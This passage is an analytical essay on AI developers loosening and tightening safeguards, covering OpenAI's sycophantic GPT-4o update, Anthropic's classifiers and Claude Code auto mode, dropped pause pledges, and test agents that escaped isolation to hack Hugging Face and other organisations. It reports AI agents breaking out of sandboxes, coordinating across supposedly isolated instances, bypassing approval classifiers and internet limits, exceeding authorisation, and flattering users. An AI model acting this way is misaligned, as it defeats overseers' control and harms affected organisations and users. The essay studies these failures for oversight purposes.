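OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, which gave testers' judgement more authority. OpenAI published no count of people harmed, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

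### Restrictions adopted for mental health

Six months later, on 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would loosen some of ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, but had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also planned to allow erotic content for verified adults from December.

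Altman argued that better protection had replaced the restrictions. That is a stronger reason than the rarity of the problem, but he published no test results with the announcement. Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Even with the previous spring's 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people a week, so this safeguard is needed often.

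OpenAI also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the 9 per cent failure rate does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI did not introduce the erotic content that December. Because model updates and rule changes overlapped, outsiders can't tell what effect relaxing the restrictions had on its own.

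### Classifiers that block less

In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model could give serious help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards, which included classifiers on both requests and answers.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if it concluded the model was below the danger threshold. That would be a sound reason to remove them, because a test of what the model can do is direct evidence about how much harm it could cause without them. A low number of attacks would be much weaker evidence, since the classifiers may discourage attackers.

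That September, Anthropic applied the same safety level to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meanwhile, it worked on reducing false alarms, which fell in all the figures it published.

| Date | System | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First research version | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A tenth as many false alarms as first described, half as many as in May |
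| December 2025 | Two-stage classifier | 0.05% of queries refused |
| August 2026 | Biology classifier, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| September 2026 | Cyber classifier, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session |

The January figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and amounts to about 19 extra refusals. CyberScoop quoted Anthropic's September comparison. The figures have different denominators, so they don't form a single series.

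The December test is the best evidence that a classifier can become less obstructive without becoming weaker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which the new system runs on real traffic alongside the one in use. A first check that used little compute passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more careful second one, and the system refused about 1 query for every 110 that reached the second check. The paper also reports that this system was the most robust of those it compared when testers tried to get round them, so Anthropic had measured both wrongful refusals and missed attacks.

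Its evidence for the biology change of August 2026 is weaker. Claude Fable 5, released that June, had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that Anthropic had decided in April not to release it to the public. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" caused a user to be switched to a less capable model.

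Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either a medicine or a weapon). Afterwards, about 85 per cent fewer requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic gave no figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses.

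A hypothetical example shows why that omission matters. Suppose users send a million biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the old classifier diverts 200,000, including all ten. The new one diverts 30,000, which is 85 per cent fewer. The reduction would be 85 per cent whether the new classifier caught all ten dangerous requests or only five. The old classifier's false alarms also provided a safety margin, because a dangerous request that looked slightly harmless still fell inside the blocked area. Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving through this margin.

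Anthropic still has a good case for narrowing the classifier. The broad version let Anthropic release Fable 5 for other work while its staff refined the rules, but it stopped people from using the model to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. Starting strict and loosening in steps is safer than the reverse, and a company can restore a classifier much faster than an aircraft maker can refit a fire extinguisher.

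Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls the 60 per cent fall from the September change to the cyber classifier a reduction in false positives, but says that it came partly from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic used to block those requests on purpose, so that part of the fall reflects a change in policy rather than fewer false alarms. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, which is a reasonable justification for the change. But according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, Anthropic had earlier had to block the model temporarily because Amazon found a way round its cyber protections. Anthropic reported that extensive stress-testing of the new safeguards, some of it external, found no critical way round them.

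Anthropic also loosened its rule on storing customers' data when it released Fable 5.1, citing customer feedback. It can use this data to detect misuse. Eligible customers may use the model with no data retained until Anthropic introduces a system, still in development, that would store the data on customers' own infrastructure. Anthropic planned to introduce it from autumn 2026, so the change appears to loosen one safety layer before its replacement is ready.

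### A pledge dropped for other reasons

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company cited competition and a political climate hostile to regulation, and did not claim that tests had shown the pledge to be unnecessary.

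The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the leading models. Whether that is right depends on what rivals would do, which can't be learned by testing a model. Critics had questioned Anthropic's commitments before. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prompted discussion of whether the company had altered an earlier promise around the release of Opus 4. Dropping a pledge removes a protection, but it resembles decisions made under pressure from rivals, like Boeing's in 2011, more than those based on good results.

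### Who approves an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and a later figure is 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not by itself show whether users were reviewing carefully, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

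Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, itself a Claude model. The system first allows actions that can't do much harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A quick filter checks the rest and sends anything suspicious to a slower check that reasons about it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. This makes the agent and the classifier less likely to fail together, though Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to overlook mistakes it would make itself.

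Anthropic reported that, on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and the full system blocked only 0.4 per cent. But the full system also let through more dangerous actions, 17 per cent compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone. These last two figures come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent.

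The 52 cases are also a selected sample, like Wald's returning bombers. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder to recognise, the classifier probably misses more than 17 per cent of dangerous actions. Anthropic said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

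Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

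| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

By the table's counts, which follow from Anthropic's figures, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the testers and the classifier had made errors independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Keeping both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent, so a tired human reviewer adds little protection as a backup here.

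That conclusion may not apply to engineers working on their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing to lose. An engineer about to change a live database might read the prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to such systems.

Auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, so they may attempt more dangerous actions. Auto mode lets through 11 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 86 per cent for the testers, so by the overcompensation formula it remains better than the testers unless attempts rise nearly eightfold. It is slightly worse than an engineer who catches 90 per cent, even if attempts don't rise.

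Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions. For example, if both modes had the same total number of sessions, and the system flagged 100 manual sessions, six of them harmful, and 300 auto mode sessions, seven of them harmful, auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions.

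In an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, since only about 1 attempt in 1,100 succeeded without it. The test also repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the upper bound on the success rate from the rule of three may be closer to 4 per cent than to 0.4 per cent.

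In another outside test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, found more weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across attacks that included a set Anthropic had never seen.

Many users had already weakened the manual prompts, much as machine operators bypass safety guards. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, so it adds a safety layer for users who had stopped checking, although it removes one for those who still checked.

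On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on some plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but automated runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

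### Are AI companies normalising deviance?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that AI companies are repeating the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. Their models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can influence their input, but companies increasingly let the output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human oversight. He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

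In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) connected this to his own worry that nobody would take the danger of prompt injection seriously until it caused a spectacular loss. The rule of three supports both men's main point, since a few thousand sessions without an attack would be weak evidence of safety even if conditions stayed the same. Attackers also have reason to wait until agents control something worth stealing.

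The best reply to Rehberger is the later evidence on auto mode, although Anthropic did not offer it as one. Anthropic inserted dangerous commands on purpose, compared human approval with its replacement, and published the misses, rather than relying on a record without accidents. If human approval stops only about one dangerous command in seven, keeping it because it is established could be more complacent than replacing it.

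The reply depends on tests that Anthropic, which sells the product, ran or commissioned. In testing Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that the model can still sometimes bypass approvals and auto-mode classifiers. Evidence about one product also can't refute a claim about an industry. Rehberger's description seems to fit users who switched off their own prompts better than it fits Anthropic's decision to replace them. To show that it fits companies generally, he would need records of standards loosening after uneventful use, which few companies publish.

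### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without any attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and agents in the test got out of an environment meant to be isolated. They also entered OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

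OpenAI had deliberately weakened several safeguards. It said in its first statement that the models were less likely to refuse hacking requests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says they ran with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and the monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox were both off.

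OpenAI tested the model without refusals and classifiers to measure what it could do, not because earlier results had been good. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as routine testing of the underlying abilities of a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. A developer who wants to know what a model could do without its safeguards has to switch them off.

Monitoring is different because it doesn't reduce what an agent can do, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities with the monitors running. OpenAI later said that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With refusals, classifiers and monitoring all reduced, OpenAI was relying mainly on isolation, and a large number of agents shared any weaknesses it had.

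METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

CyberScoop reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If staff saw it and carried on because no harm had followed, that would be the sequence Vaughan described. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their investigation left out most of the period in which people might have become used to the warning signs.

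Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. These incidents had a different origin, because staff apparently believed that the tests were isolated when they were not. Nobody had decided that isolation was unnecessary. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Axios noted that Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

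The UK government's AI Security Institute made a similar measurement in a simulation, without involving anyone's real systems. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure how the product behaves with its classifiers on. They suggest that the classifiers and other limits matter more for the newer model, because it completed such attacks more often.

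### Safeguards added and releases withheld

Companies also tightened controls in 2026, in some cases delaying their own releases and training. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release in April. After the July breach, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and alerts and centralized its incident response. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

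In the same month that Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier and made auto mode the default, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic loosened some safeguards after encouraging test results and tightened others after incidents.

The August pauses also came six months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so the company was still willing to pause voluntarily without one. But a pledge matters most when pausing is expensive and a rival is close behind, and a halt of several weeks to part of its work is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in that situation.

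OpenAI tightened its precautions again in September. An agent in a training run had got past a restriction on internet access, and *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. As of the end of September, OpenAI planned to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

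OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In April 2025, the company had released an update because its measurements looked good, despite a vaguer warning. This time the measurements were bad, so the decision was easier to justify internally, though probably more expensive.

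Our knowledge of all these steps depends on the companies' own accounts. Outsiders can see that a product has not been released, but they can't check from public evidence whether a training run has stopped. The pauses are also too recent to show whether the new safeguards work.

### Which cases fit the pattern

The table sorts these changes by whether a developer removed or loosened a layer because tests had gone well or a threat looked minor.

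| Change | Main ground | Measured without the layer? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers overruled on GPT-4o | Good tests, users' approval | No, harm not measured | Clear |
| Approval prompts replaced by auto mode | Trial against human reviewers | Yes | Clear |
| ChatGPT restrictions relaxed | Problems said to be mitigated | Not published | Partial |
| Biology classifier narrowed | Too many false alarms | Misses not published | Partial |
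| Cyber classifier narrowed | False alarms, use by defenders | Stress-tested before release | Partial |
| OpenAI's safeguards off in July | Measuring full ability | The test was the measurement | Partial |
| Opus 4 safeguards | Precaution; removal only an option | Not applicable | Not comparable |
| Pause pledge dropped | Competition and politics | No | Not comparable |
| Anthropic's open test environments | Mistake in setting up | No | Not comparable |
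| Classifiers off in the British tests | Measuring full ability | Yes, in simulation | Not comparable |

OpenAI's July tests are a partial example because the company switched safeguards off for a legitimate reason but seems to have trusted the tests' isolation despite earlier signs of trouble. The example would be clear if company records showed that staff had seen those signs and judged them harmless, but it would not be comparable if nobody had noticed them.

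The two clear cases support opposite conclusions. OpenAI relied on a measurement that couldn't detect the fault and withdrew its update within days. Anthropic tested the human check and its replacement on the same commands, and the replacement did much better than the people in that trial. Hardly any of the designers in the earlier cases made such a comparison. The two cases became public because OpenAI apologised and Anthropic had a product to promote, and they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

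Secrecy makes it hard to count how often developers weaken or add safeguards. A developer can raise the threshold at which a classifier acts without users seeing any change, and if no harm follows, outsiders won't know the safeguard was weakened. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and that its release notes said too little. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to give worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. It disclosed this on page 13 of a long document, and after an outcry it decided to divert those requests visibly to a weaker model instead.

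Even when the public knows of an incident, companies largely control the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the facts of the Hugging Face breach came out piecemeal, weeks after the event. The most useful missing figures are fairly ordinary, such as how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, how often human reviewers catch what software missed, and how many safeguards a company has loosened without incident.

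In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could collect the missing figures if they are allowed to choose which months to examine and to publish what they find.
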